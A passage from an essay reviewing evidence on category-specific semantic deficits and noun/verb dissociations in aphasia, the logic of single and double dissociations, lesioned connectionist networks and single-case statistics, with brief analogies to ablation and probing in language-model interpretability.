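Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, tried to show that the sensory/functional account could explain this loss as well. They first checked its assumption that knowledge of living things is mainly about appearance and knowledge of objects is mainly about function. Forty-two students read dictionary definitions of the things in Warrington and Shallice's picture test. Half of the students underlined every description of a thing's appearance, and the other half underlined every description of what it does or is for. For living things, they underlined an average of 2.68 visual and 0.35 functional descriptions, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. For objects, the averages were 1.57 and 1.11, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Visual descriptions therefore outnumbered functional ones even for objects, which contradicts that half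 of the original claim.

The researchers then built a small artificial neural network with 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning. Sixty of the meaning units stood for visual attributes and 20 for functional ones, following the overall ratio in the definitions. The researchers represented ten living things and ten objects as random patterns of +1 and −1. A living thing used on average 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and an object used 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units. Name and picture units had no direct connection, so the network could link a name to a picture only through the meaning units.

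On each processing cycle, a unit receives the dot product of the other units' activity and the strengths of their connections to it, then adjusts its own activity, which stays between −1 and +1. The researchers record the result after ten cycles. Training changed the connection strengths until each picture produced the right meaning and name, and each name the right meaning and picture.

After training, they destroyed a share of either the visual or the functional units at random. They counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19.

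| Share of units destroyed | Visual damage: living things | Visual damage: objects | Functional damage: living things | Functional damage: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 86% | 91% | 100% | 93% |
| 60% | 70% | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 100% | 73% |

The share of meaning units that each item loses explains much of the table. Without its visual units, a living thing keeps 2.1 of its 18.2 meaning units (about 12%), while an object keeps 6.7 of 16.1 (about 42%). Without functional units, a living thing keeps 88% and an object 58%. Functional damage can therefore impair knowledge of objects more than knowledge of living things, even though objects also have more visual attributes than functional ones. The pattern was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with shorter training, longer training,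 a different training rule, or equal numbers of visual and functional units.

The network also lost functional knowledge of living things when only its visual units were damaged. A unit reaches its proper activity only with support from other units in the same pattern. The two or so functional units of a living thing get most of their support from visual units and cannot sustain the right activity without them. Farah and McClelland call this a need for a "critical mass". It would explain why JBR could not even report that parrots talk.

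No unit in this network stands for living things, and the category exists only in how the patterns were chosen. The patterns were random, so two living things resembled each other only by chance and through their mix of attributes. A researcher who ablated the visual units and compared 5% with 73% would still have been strongly tempted to label those units "living things". The result shows that visual damage alone can produce such a deficit. It doesn't show that this happened in JBR, because the researchers chose the proportions of visual and functional units, and the patients' brains may have had different proportions.

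### Is visual knowledge worse than functional knowledge?

Both accounts now allowed for poor functional knowledge of living things, so the test had to compare how much visual and functional knowledge a patient had lost. In the network, visual damage reduced functional knowledge of living things, but it reduced visual knowledge more. If a patient has instead lost the category itself, both kinds of knowledge should be reduced about equally. Neuropsychologists can check this by asking a patient about the appearance and use of living things, and then about the appearance and use of objects.

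Some early cases favoured the sensory/functional account. Basso, Capitani and Laiacona (1988) asked a patient about words he had failed to match with pictures, most of them names of living things. He answered 35 of 42 functional questions correctly, such as whether an animal lives in Italy or in the desert. On visual questions, such as whether the animal has a smooth back or a hump, he was guessing. But visual questions may be harder, and if difficulty isn't controlled, the difference can look like a loss of visual knowledge, just as it can look like a loss of knowledge of living things.

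Most later cases contradicted the earlier ones. GR and FM did badly on questions about both the perceptual attributes of living things and their associations, such as use and habitat. *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain* (Caramazza and Shelton, 1998) then reported a new patient, EW, who had more difficulty naming animals than naming nonliving things or fruit and vegetables. She did badly on visual questions about animals, such as whether a whale has legs, and on non-visual ones, such as whether dogs are domestic animals, but she performed normally on the same types of question about other things. She also had trouble judging whether a picture showed a real animal or an invented one, but she could do this for objects.

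EW's case is evidence against the sensory/functional account for two reasons. First, knowledge of fruit and vegetables depends heavily on appearance, so damage to visual attributes should have impaired it along with her knowledge of animals. Second, her knowledge of animals was poor for both visual and non-visual attributes, whereas the network predicts a larger loss for visual ones. Mahon and Caramazza list at least six studies that also found no greater loss for visual attributes.

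If loss of visual knowledge causes the deficit for living things, everyone with poor visual knowledge should have that deficit. But Lambon Ralph and colleagues (1998) described a patient who knew less about how things look than about what they are for, and who was, if anything, slightly worse on nonliving things. A defender of the sensory/functional account can divide sensory knowledge more finely, for example by proposing that colour is especially important for fruit, but Mahon and Caramazza cite cases against the resulting predictions too. One patient had a deficit for fruit and vegetables without any special difficulty with colour, while others had lost knowledge of colours and were no worse on fruit and vegetables than on other things.

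Borgo and Shallice (2001, 2003) offered a different defence of the sensory/functional account. They reported that knowledge of materials, drinks and edible substances, which people also identify by sensory qualities, was impaired together with knowledge of living things. Laiacona, Capitani and Caramazza (2003), in *Category-specific semantic deficits do not reflect the sensory/functional organization of the brain*, replied with a patient who did badly on living things but had no deficit for these sensory categories. This is stronger evidence than the association, because two abilities may fail together either because they depend on the same knowledge or because an illness damaged two neighbouring areas, and herpes encephalitis damages large areas. When one ability fails without the other, it is harder to argue that both depend on the same knowledge. Other patients have shown similar dissociations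 between musical instruments and living things, and between body parts and nonliving things, so the exceptions that once supported the sensory/functional account are now weaker evidence for it.

### Animals as a category of their own

Caramazza and Shelton concluded that some of these deficits really are specific to a category of knowledge. Their *domain-specific* account holds that people evolved separate systems, with separate neural mechanisms, for knowledge of the animate and the inanimate, because recognising animals quickly mattered for survival. In Mahon and Caramazza's version, the possible domains are animals, plants, other people and tools. If the account is right, some deficits should be narrower than "living things", and researchers have found some that are. Hart and colleagues (1985), in *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction*, described a patient who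 performed normally on a large set of language tests but consistently failed to name fruits and vegetables. Another patient, APA, had lost knowledge of particular people and could not name famous faces, although her recognition of faces as such was intact.

Patients may fail to name things because they have lost the words rather than the knowledge, so the fruit-and-vegetable case is weaker evidence than EW, who also failed on questions about animals. The patients' scores give even less support to the evolutionary part of the account. EW's case shows that brain damage can impair knowledge of animals while largely sparing knowledge of fruit, vegetables and objects, but not whether this separation was present at birth or developed as she learned about animals.

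The deficit might also have developed without any separate system for animals. Attributes of living things tend to occur together, so something with eyes usually has a mouth, moves and breathes. Several researchers have argued that this *correlated structure* alone could produce category deficits. Attributes that occur together support one another, so a network can often restore one of them from the rest after light damage. An attribute that belongs to only one animal, such as a zebra's stripes, has less of this support. A patient might therefore lose what distinguishes a zebra from a horse and still know that both are animals, as JBR and SBY often did. Objects have a different balance of shared and distinctive attributes, and their distinctive attributes often occur with a matching function, as a blade does with cutting.

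Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues (1998) tested this idea in an artificial network. They put different types of attribute in different regions of the network but gave categories no regions of their own. Category deficits appeared after both localised and widespread damage, and they depended mainly on how the correlated attributes were distributed. The network's predictions about how knowledge of living things and artefacts would decline as damage spread agreed with existing data from patients, including people with Alzheimer's disease. Because Alzheimer's affects much of the brain, it would be strange if it selectively damaged an area for animals.

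The same idea explains much of the evidence against the sensory/functional account. If animals are grouped by attributes of every kind, losing knowledge of animals should affect visual and functional knowledge alike, as EW's answers showed. Laiacona, Capitani and Caramazza judged their own patient's results to be a problem for theories based on separate sensory and functional stores, but consistent with both the domain-specific and the correlated-structure accounts. The test could distinguish a loss of visual knowledge from a loss of knowledge about animals, but it could not show whether animals are an inherited category or a cluster of attributes that occur together.

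### What 79 cases have in common

By 2003 there were enough patients to check whether the cases agreed. Capitani and colleagues reviewed the published studies and found 79 with enough information for their purposes. In 61 of them the patient did disproportionately worse on biological things, and in the other 18 on artefacts. They considered the data interpretable, both statistically and theoretically, in fewer than half of all the cases reported over two decades.

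The imbalance between 61 and 18 cases does not by itself favour any account. Knowledge of living things may be more vulnerable, or herpes encephalitis may happen to damage brain areas that matter for it. Some of the excess may also come from unmatched items, or from comparisons with healthy people whose scores were too close to perfect to show which category they found harder. The 18 cases with the opposite pattern are more informative than one might expect from their number, because a general disadvantage for living things would make such cases harder to find.

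The reviewers found that brain damage could independently affect knowledge of animals, of fruit and vegetables, and of artefacts. A deficit for a category did not regularly come with a deficit for one kind of knowledge. For many of these patients, "living things" had therefore been too broad a label and "visual knowledge" a mistaken one. The three categories fit the domain-specific account that Caramazza, one of the reviewers, had helped to propose. They do not refute the correlated-structure account, since animals and fruit also have different clusters of attributes.

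Mahon and Caramazza describe a field that has since moved from single explanations to complex models that combine assumptions from several accounts. Using evidence from patients and brain imaging, they conclude that both an object's domain and the sense through which people know it constrain how the brain organises knowledge. Although they favour the domain-specific account, they accept much of Warrington and Shallice's argument that the kind of attribute matters, but not that it explains the deficits alone.

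## Do noun and verb deficits reflect grammar, meaning or imageability?

Neuropsychologists have had a similar argument about grammar. Some people with *aphasia*, a loss of language after brain damage, produce nouns much more easily than verbs, and others do better with verbs. In *Verb Retrieval in Aphasia*, Berndt, Mitchum and colleagues (1997) tested eleven patients. Five had significantly more trouble with verbs, two had more trouble with nouns, and four showed no difference.

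"Verb deficit" seems a safe label for a patient who can name a pineapple but not what a yawning man is doing. But most of these tests use pictures, so their nouns name objects and their verbs name actions. The nouns also tend to have higher *imageability*, which researchers measure by asking healthy people how easily each word calls up a mental image. The patient may have lost a grammatical class, knowledge of actions, or only the ability to retrieve words that are hard to picture. These explanations make different predictions about other words:

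| Word | If verbs are lost | If knowledge of actions is lost | If hard-to-picture words are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| pineapple | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| to collect | fails | fails | fails |
| somersault | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| to deserve | fails | succeeds | fails |
| truth | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

Picture tests consist mostly of words like "pineapple" and "to collect", for which explanations based on grammar, meaning and imageability make the same predictions. Berndt and colleagues pointed out that apparent verb deficits might really be deficits for actions. They could rule out the simpler explanation that patients cannot tell from a still drawing what somebody is doing, because their patients named actions no better from film than from drawings.

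### Verbs lost in speech but not in writing

In 1991 Caramazza and Hillis described two patients whose trouble with verbs depended on how they had to answer. HW did worse with verbs than with nouns when naming pictures or reading aloud, but not when writing. SJD did so only when writing. If HW had lost knowledge of actions, the deficit should have appeared in writing too. The fault therefore seemed to lie at a later stage, when a person retrieves the word's sound or spelling. Caramazza and Hillis concluded that the brain stores sounds and spellings separately and organises both by grammatical class.

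However, both patients had trouble with verbs, and verbs might simply be harder to retrieve. Hillis and Caramazza (1995), in *Representation of Grammatical Categories of Words in the Brain*, answered this objection with a third patient, EBA, who had suffered two strokes. Her deficit changed direction between tasks:

| Task | Nouns correct | Verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures aloud | 12% | 72% |
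| Matching spoken words to pictures | 100% | 100% |
| Matching written words to pictures | 98% | 43% |
| Reading words aloud | 9% | 33% |

Two patients, EBA and HW, named the same set of pictures aloud. EBA named 10% of the nouns and 70% of the verbs correctly, while HW named 53% of the nouns and 20% of the verbs correctly, so neither word class was harder for both patients.

EBA's scores for reading aloud are what one would expect from two separate faults. She could not sound out unfamiliar words, so she could read a word aloud only by recognising it and then retrieving its pronunciation. If she recognised 43% of written verbs and could say 72% of verbs, she should have read about 31% of them aloud, and she read 33%. For nouns the same calculation gives 12%, and she read 9%.

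Imageability does not explain these results well. When speaking, EBA failed on nouns, which are easier to picture than verbs. When she had to tell real written words from invented ones, she accepted 24 of 26 nouns but only 15 of 26 verbs. Concreteness probably did not cause this difference, because in a separate list she recognised 16 of 21 concrete nouns and 16 of 21 abstract ones.

A division between objects and actions is harder to rule out. Hillis and Caramazza gave EBA definitions of 16 words that have unrelated meanings as a noun and as a verb. She produced 12 from the verb's definition but only 3 from the noun's. She said "shed" for what dogs do with a heavy coat, but could not say it for a small building that holds tools. She could evidently pronounce the word, so her difficulty was retrieving it as a noun. But "shed" also names an object in one definition and an action in the other,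 so the test does not separate grammar from meaning. EBA understood both kinds of word when she heard them, so she had not lost their meanings, but her store of pronunciations might still have been divided into names for objects and names for actions. She read aloud only 1 of 21 abstract nouns, which suggests that her trouble extended beyond objects, but this is weak evidence without abstract verbs for comparison.

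Crepaldi, Aggujaro and colleagues, in *Noun-verb dissociation in aphasia*, call this account uneconomical because it requires the brain to record a word's class four times, in separate stores for hearing, reading, speaking and writing, when once might be enough. The objection is reasonable, but a single-store account has to explain why EBA failed on nouns in one task and on verbs in another.

### Invented words

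In a series of studies, Shapiro, Caramazza and others tried to remove meaning from the test. They asked patients to produce the plural of a noun or the third-person form of a verb. Some words were real, and others were invented words used as nouns ("the wugs") or verbs ("he wugs"). Some patients had particular difficulty with only one of these tasks, even when the words were invented.

Invented words are a strong control because they have no established meaning, frequency or familiar picture. The same invented word can serve as a noun or a verb, and in English "wugs" can be either a plural noun or a third-person singular verb. Using invented words also removes differences that researchers did not think to measure, which matching real words cannot reliably do.

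Shapiro ran the same kind of test on healthy people, in an experiment described in Harvard Magazine's *Neurons Sort Nouns*. A magnetic current briefly interrupted activity in the left frontal lobe. People then completed sentences with verbs more slowly than sentences with nouns, even when the verbs were made up. Shapiro took this as good evidence that the effect reflected grammatical function rather than stored meanings.

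Crepaldi and colleagues object that a patient can have trouble with inflection, the changing of a word's ending, without having trouble with the word class. A patient who cannot form "he wugs" may have lost the rule for marking the third person but still have verbs as a class. Losing that rule would not explain why a patient fails to name pictures of actions, since naming them does not require the ending. The English *-s* is also so regular that a speaker can add it without retrieving any stored word.

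Playing devil's advocate, Moseley and Pulvermüller (2014), in *Nouns, verbs, objects, actions, and abstractions*, question whether invented words are free of meaning. To an English speaker, "to wug" suggests an action and "the wug" suggests a thing. They note that the earlier studies had not tested this possibility. The same problem would arise if a researcher asked a language model how to slip some "zib" into a neighbour's tea unnoticed. If a "harmful intent" feature was active on this prompt, the names of known poisons could not be the cause, but the other words might be, because they suggest a poisoning.

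### Are verbs like tools?

Bird, Howard and Franklin proposed in 2000 that many noun and verb deficits reflect meaning. They extended the sensory/functional account to verbs, arguing that sensory attributes matter even less for the actions verbs name than for artefacts.

Damage to sensory attributes should therefore impair nouns more than verbs and, as in Farah and McClelland's network, living things more than artefacts. Researchers can test this prediction without using any verbs by comparing performance on animals and tools in patients with a noun deficit.

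Bi, Han and colleagues (2005), in *Are verbs like inanimate objects?*, tested the prediction on ZBL, a man who had had two strokes. Across two picture sets, he named 50 of 64 actions but only 26 of 64 objects. According to the prediction, he should therefore have done worse with animals than with artefacts, but he answered 83% of questions about animals correctly and 73% of those about artefacts. He also did better with animals in two sets of pictures where the animals and artefacts had similar familiarity and word frequency, although the difference was statistically significant in only one.

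Shapiro (2000), in *Grammatical class in lexical production and morphological processing*, describes another patient whose noun deficit cannot be explained by a loss of sensory attributes. This patient produced nouns less well than verbs but handled concrete nouns better than abstract ones. Sensory loss should have impaired concrete nouns more. These cases show that sensory loss cannot explain every noun deficit, and Bi and colleagues conclude no more than that. Sensory loss could still explain the deficits of other patients.

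### Sixteen patients and two tests

Bird, Howard and Franklin (2003) had more success with imageability in *Verbs and nouns*. They found that patients with a verb deficit also had particular trouble with nouns that were hard to picture. Some patients read and wrote verbs worse than nouns even when the noun and the verb were the same word, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for imageability.

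Crepaldi and colleagues then ran probably the most instructive experiment in this dispute, because they controlled imageability in two ways on the same patients. They chose sixteen Italian speakers with mild to moderate aphasia, all of whom had done worse with verbs than with nouns when naming 50 drawings of objects and 50 of actions. The nouns and verbs did not differ significantly in how common they were, how early people learn them or how typical the drawings were. But on a scale from 1 to 7, the nouns had an average imageability of 6.0 and the verbs 4.6, and 33 of the 50 verbs had lower ratings than any of the nouns. Choosing different drawings would not have removed this difference, since it is hard to draw something that reliably makes people say an abstract noun.

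The second test therefore used sentences. A patient heard *A Maria piace conversare* ("Maria likes to converse") and had to complete *A Maria piace la ...* with *conversazione* ("conversation"). On other trials the noun came first and the patient supplied the verb. The researchers used each of the 45 sentence pairs in both directions, with a half-hour break between the two. Average imageability was now 4.3 for nouns and 4.5 for verbs. Italian has several ways of turning a verb into a noun, so patients could not rely on one regular ending as they might with the English *-s*.

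On average, the patients named 73% of the nouns and 35% of the verbs from drawings. With sentences they produced 58% of the nouns and 56% of the verbs, so a gap of 38 percentage points had shrunk to 2. The averages conceal large differences between patients, as four of them show:

| Patient | Drawings: nouns | Drawings: verbs | Sentences: nouns | Sentences: verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 28% | 82% | 27% |
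| 4 | 78% | 32% | 29% | 42% |
| 12 | 84% | 44% | 73% | 69% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 60% | 89% |

Patients 2 and 9 still had a significant verb deficit with sentences. The other fourteen did not, and three of them now did significantly worse with nouns. One of the fourteen was borderline, with 56% of nouns and 36% of verbs correct, so the test may have been too small to detect that patient's deficit.

The label "verb deficit" fitted all sixteen patients equally well on the first test. After the second, it was doubtful for most but still plausible for two. The drawings could not have shown which two, because patients 2 and 4 scored almost the same on them. An average over many patients, or many features in a model, can therefore support the conclusion that a kind of label is usually wrong even though a few of the labels are right.

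### Did imageability explain the other fourteen?

For their other control, the researchers returned to the scores from the drawings and used logistic regression, which estimates how much each property of a word affects the chance of a right answer while holding the other properties constant. Word class remained significant for patients 4, 6 and 10. The two patients who had a verb deficit with sentences were among the thirteen for whom word class was no longer significant, so the two ways of controlling for the same correlate identified entirely different patients.

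A likely reason is that the imageability ratings of the nouns and verbs in the drawings barely overlapped. The regression had few words that could separate word class from imageability, so each patient's result depended heavily on those few. An interpretability researcher would have the same difficulty adjusting for violent wording in a dataset where nearly every harmful prompt is violently worded.

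The sentence test has a weakness of its own. The patients' score on verbs rose from 35% to 56%, although the verbs were no easier to picture than before. Lower imageability can explain why they did worse with nouns, but not why they did better with verbs. Crepaldi and colleagues suggest that the sentence itself helped. A verb has an *argument structure*, the set of roles that go with it. For example, "pour" needs someone who pours and something to pour. A sentence with a gap for the verb already contains those roles, which would help a patient whose knowledge of argument structure was damaged. It would help less with nouns, which depend less on such roles.

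Hearing a related word might also have made the answer easier to retrieve. The researchers reply that this should have helped with nouns too, whereas the noun score fell by 15 points. However, lower imageability could have outweighed the help. The verbs in the sentences were also more common than those in the drawings, averaging about 37 occurrences in a collection of 500,000 words compared with 14. This probably mattered little, since word frequency alone did not significantly predict any patient's success in the sentence test.

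The researchers meant to change only imageability, but they had to change the task as well. If the sentences did supply missing argument structure, some of the fourteen had a real verb deficit that the new test hid. Imageability could then explain at most fourteen of the deficits.

Sensitivity to imageability could be a consequence of a verb deficit. Luzzatti and Chierchia suggested that patients with damaged argument structure try to reconstruct it from a mental picture of the action. This would work better for actions that are easy to picture, so an underlying problem with verbs would look like a problem with imageability. Alternatively, severe damage to the left side of the brain may force patients to rely on the right side, whose vocabulary is mainly common, concrete nouns. The verb deficit and the effect of imageability would then have the same cause. Crepaldi and colleagues see no clear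 reason to reject either explanation and think each may be true of some patients.

### Patients not chosen for a verb deficit

Alyahya, Halai and colleagues (2018), in *Noun and verb processing in aphasia*, tested 48 people with aphasia after a stroke, who were not selected for trouble with either nouns or verbs. They used 32 nouns and 32 verbs matched for imageability, frequency, familiarity, length, the age at which people learn them and picture complexity. The patients named an average of 17.5 nouns and 18.4 verbs, not a significant difference. In a comprehension test, they averaged 28.3 nouns and 28.7 verbs. With 18 nouns and 18 verbs that were not matched, they named an average of 10.2 nouns and 8.9 verbs, a significant difference.

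Only two of the 48 patients showed a significant difference when naming the matched words, and both did better with verbs. At the usual threshold, 48 tests would produce about that many significant results by chance. However, a patient who names about half the words would need a gap of roughly eight words out of 32 to reach significance, so the test could have missed moderate deficits. A real verb deficit may also be rare. Crepaldi and colleagues selected sixteen patients for having a verb deficit and found that only two kept it.

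Imageability was the only property that significantly predicted how many patients could name a word, but the model explained only about 4% of the variation between words. That figure may be low partly because the researchers chose words with similar imageability. Even so, it is a reason not to relabel every patient's "verb deficit" as an "imageability deficit".

### Word class in brain scans

Researchers can also study word classes in healthy brains using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Shapiro, Moo and Caramazza (2006), in *Cortical signatures of noun and verb production*, scanned English speakers as they produced nouns or verbs in short phrases. According to the Harvard Gazette (2006), the words included invented ones ("he zibs"), concrete and abstract ones ("head" and "idea", "run" and "enjoy"), and irregular forms such as "geese". The areas that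 responded to only one of the two classes were the same for all these kinds of word. This favours grammar over knowledge of actions as the explanation, since "enjoy" does not describe a bodily movement.

Moseley and Pulvermüller used a crossed design and came to the opposite conclusion. Eighteen people silently read 40 words of each of four kinds, all similar in length and frequency:

| | Nouns | Verbs |
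|---|---|---|
| Concrete | mouse, cheese, spade | peel, chomp, skate |
| Abstract | clue, jape, truce | faze, bide, glean |

If the brain separates words by grammar, nouns and verbs should differ for both concrete and abstract words. If it separates them by meaning, they should differ only for concrete words, where the nouns name things and the verbs name bodily actions. Concrete verbs produced more activity than concrete nouns in part of the motor cortex, which controls movement. The researchers found no such difference for abstract words. They also found no generally stronger response to verbs in areas of the temporal lobe where an earlier study had reported one.

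This result is good evidence that meaning contributes to the difference between concrete nouns and verbs. It is weaker evidence that grammar contributes nothing, because a study of eighteen people could easily miss a small difference between abstract words. Most of the concrete nouns named animals, so part of the result may be specific to animals rather than true of objects in general.

The two experiments also used different tasks. Shapiro and colleagues had people produce words with the right endings, whereas the other experiment had them read single words silently, which requires little grammar. Both results could be correct if the brain treats nouns and verbs differently mainly when a person has to use them grammatically. But then the objection to the invented-word tests applies here too, because an area active while people inflect verbs might carry out the inflection without representing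 the grammatical class.

Chinese is a useful test case because its words have few endings that mark them as nouns or verbs. *Neural Representation of Chinese Word Classes* (Luo, Deng and Sun, 2026) combined brain-imaging results from 23 publications. Activity for nouns clustered in the left parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, while activity for verbs clustered in frontal areas and several areas further back. The analysis found no area that the two classes clearly shared.

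Luo and colleagues nevertheless warn against treating this division as purely grammatical, because Chinese nouns and verbs also differ in meaning, imageability and the roles they play in sentences. Their main analysis compared 8 sets of results for nouns with 15 for verbs, each measured against rest or another baseline. The tasks ranged from naming pictures to judging phrases, so a difference between the two maps could come from the tasks. Comparing nouns and verbs directly within one experiment would avoid this problem, but only 5 of the 28 sets of results they collected came from such comparisons.

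## What do dissociations, ablation and steering prove?

Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Brain damage is better evidence of that, and so is its counterpart in language models, *ablation*, in which a researcher removes a feature's contribution while the model runs. If a model stops refusing when a researcher ablates a feature labelled "harmful intent", it could still be wrong to infer that the model refuses because it detects harmful intent. Neuropsychologists made inferences of this form from their patients, and critics found several ways such inferences can be wrong.

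### One deficit or two opposite ones

In a *single dissociation*, damage impairs one ability and spares another, or impairs it less. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) uses a damaged knee to explain why this is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate. Someone with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run, because both activities use the knee and running demands more of it. A patient who can name tools but not animals may likewise have one general impairment that shows up first on the harder pictures.

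A *double dissociation* adds a second patient with the reverse pattern. Somebody who could run but not walk could not have the same problem in a milder form. But some pairs of opposite patients still have a single explanation, as these invented scores show:

| | Animals named | Tools named |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 80% | 60% |
| Patient B | 20% | 40% |

Patient A does better with animals than with tools, and patient B does better with tools than with animals, yet A scores higher than B on both. Perhaps both tasks draw on one resource, and mild damage affects tools more while severe damage affects animals more. Neuropsychologists call this a *resource artefact*. To exclude it, Shallice required a crossover, in which A scores higher than B on one task and lower on the other. If both scores can only fall as the resource declines, the patient with more of it left cannot do worse on either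 task, so a crossover means the patients differ in more than severity.

### Double dissociations without modules

Many neuropsychologists went further and took double dissociations as evidence of *modules*, separate parts of the mind that each do one job. In 1995 Plaut challenged this inference with an artificial network that had learned to read 40 words. He wanted to explain two patients with a reading disorder. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while the other read 13% and 67%.

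According to *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005), activity in the network passed from units for letters, through a hidden layer, to 98 units for attributes of meaning. A set of "clean-up" units exchanged activity with the meaning units and corrected their errors. When Plaut removed connections between the letters and the hidden layer, the network had more trouble with abstract words. When he removed connections to the clean-up units, it had more trouble with concrete words.

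Both sets of connections processed both kinds of word. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more attributes, so they could benefit more from the clean-up units and depended less on the direct route from the letters. Labelling the clean-up units "concrete words" would therefore be as wrong as labelling the visual units in Farah and McClelland's network "living things".

Random damage to either set of connections could also produce either deficit. Malharin and colleagues looked for the same result in a simpler network. They connected 51 letter units directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another, and trained ten of these networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. They then made ten copies of each network and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most of the 100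 copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always affected concrete words more.

They counted each damaged copy on one side or the other without requiring a minimum difference, and among 100 randomly damaged networks a few will fall on the unusual side by chance. This is Juola and Plunkett's main argument in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. Their network had a single mechanism, and its apparent double dissociations were just the two tails of a bell curve. This should worry neuropsychologists too, because the patients with the clearest dissociations become well known.

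Bullinaria attributes many such results to the small size of the networks. In a small network, a single unit can contribute so much that losing it is like losing a module. With enough hidden units, the dissociations in arbitrary directions disappeared, leaving a single dissociation in favour of whatever the network had learned best. He accepts Plaut's result, because the two damaged sites did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and thinks the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a module.

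The same chapter describes a deficit that was labelled an effect of regularity but was an effect of frequency. Marchman (1993) trained a network on English past tenses and reported that irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones. But her training data contained the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. When Bullinaria made some items 20 times as frequent as others, frequent irregular items also survived better than rare regular ones, although regular items did better at equal frequency.

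The deficit caused by damaging a network can depend on its training data. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, rebuilt a published network that stores knowledge of animals and artefacts. Cutting connections impaired naming in general when the network was trained on one data set, but made artefacts harder to name than animals when it was trained on a set from earlier work on the same model. The two sets differed in how many attributes the items had and how often those attributes occurred together. An ablation result from a single language model could likewise depend on that model's training data.

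Nick Chater, who had worked with Bullinaria on damaged networks, concluded that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to reveal cognitive structure, and that each case needs judging on its merits. This seems right. A crossover, where each patient does better than the other on one task, can rule out the explanation that one patient is simply more impaired, but it does not show what either damaged part does.

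### Patients compared only with themselves

Some of the dissociations may not have been real. *Illusions of Normality* (Laws, 2005) examined 33 case studies of patients with category deficits. In 22 of them, researchers compared the patient's scores for living and nonliving things only with each other, while in seven they compared the patient's scores with those of healthy controls. Healthy people do not find living things harder on matched pictures, but many researchers seem to have assumed that they do and that patients merely exaggerate this difficulty.

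He describes three hypothetical patients to show why this matters. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that healthy people name 90% of the living things in a test and 60% of the objects:

| | Living things | Objects | Apparent deficit | Deficit compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 90% | 60% | | |
| Patient 1 | 50% | 50% | none | living things |
| Patient 2 | 65% | 35% | objects | none |
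| Patient 3 | 60% | 45% | objects | living things |

Patient 1 has lost 40 points on living things and 10 on objects but seems to have no category deficit. Patient 2 has lost 25 points on each. Patient 3 has lost 30 points on living things and 15 on objects but seems to have trouble with objects.

A double dissociation can mislead in the same way. Suppose a fourth patient names 40% of the living things and 60% of the objects. This patient and patient 3 form a perfect crossover, yet both have lost more of their ability to name living things than objects. Laws thought that Hillis and Caramazza's two patients from 1991 came closest to a real double dissociation, since both were asked to name the same pictures, but no healthy people had named those pictures for comparison.

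### Controls who get everything right

Comparison with healthy people works only if the test is hard enough for them. If they name nearly every picture correctly, they are at *ceiling*, and their scores cannot show which category is harder.

When healthy controls score near ceiling, their scores can hide a large difference in difficulty between categories. The patient JBR named 6% of living things and 90% of objects. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that healthy people would have named 98% of the living things, and that JBR's illness divided the odds of a right answer by the same number for every picture. His odds on living things would have fallen from 49 to 1 to about 0.064 to 1, a division by about 770. His odds on objects were 9 to 1 after the illness, so they would have been roughly 6,900 to 1 before it, or 99.99% correct. Over 48 pictures of each kind, 98% and 99.99% differ by about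 one picture, which an ordinary control group would not have revealed. In principle, then, objects could have been so much easier that an equal loss everywhere produced JBR's scores. Controls at ceiling cannot rule this out, but it is unlikely, since healthy people tend to do better with living things on harder, matched tests.

Ceiling effects seem to bias results towards finding deficits for living things. Laws and colleagues tested people with Alzheimer's disease on a standard set of pictures, which healthy people found too easy, and on a harder set. The easy set exaggerated the number of deficits for living things and hid some of those for nonliving things. Some patients had a deficit for living things on one set and for nonliving things on the other.

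The same problem affects probes. A probe may score 99% on two groups of prompts that differ greatly in difficulty, and a small change in the data could then reduce one score much more than the other.

### A test for a single patient

Even good controls are usually few. A common method is to calculate a z-score, the patient's distance from the controls' average in standard deviations. This treats the average and standard deviation of perhaps ten people as if they were exactly those of the whole population, which makes patients look more abnormal than they are. Crawford, Garthwaite and others developed tests that allow for the uncertainty. When both scores are on the same scale, one can test the patient's difference between the two tasks:

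$$t = \frac{d^{*} - \bar{d}}{s_d\sqrt{(n+1)/n}}$$

Here $d^{*}$ is the patient's score for living things minus the score for objects, and $\bar{d}$ and $s_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of that difference in *n* controls. One looks up the result in the *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose ten controls have an average difference of 30 points, with a standard deviation of 6. Patient 3's difference is 15 points, so *t* = −15 / (6 × 1.049) ≈ −2.38. About 4% of healthy people would have a difference at least this unusual. The z-score would be −2.5, which corresponds to about 1%. Patient 1's *t* is −4.8 and patient 2's is 0.

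The usual definitions of a dissociation require a clear deficit on one or both tasks, as well as a difference between the patient's performance on the two. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that only the difference is logically necessary, and uses simulations to show that dropping the other requirements makes real dissociations easier to detect.

The test assumes that the controls' scores follow a normal distribution, which scores near ceiling rarely do. According to *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies* (2006), skewed scores with heavy tails can raise the rate of false alarms from the intended 5% to 14.31% for z-scores and 9.96% for the *t*-test on a single score. The *t*-test gives fewer false alarms, but it cannot make up for a task that was too easy.

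### Replies to Laws

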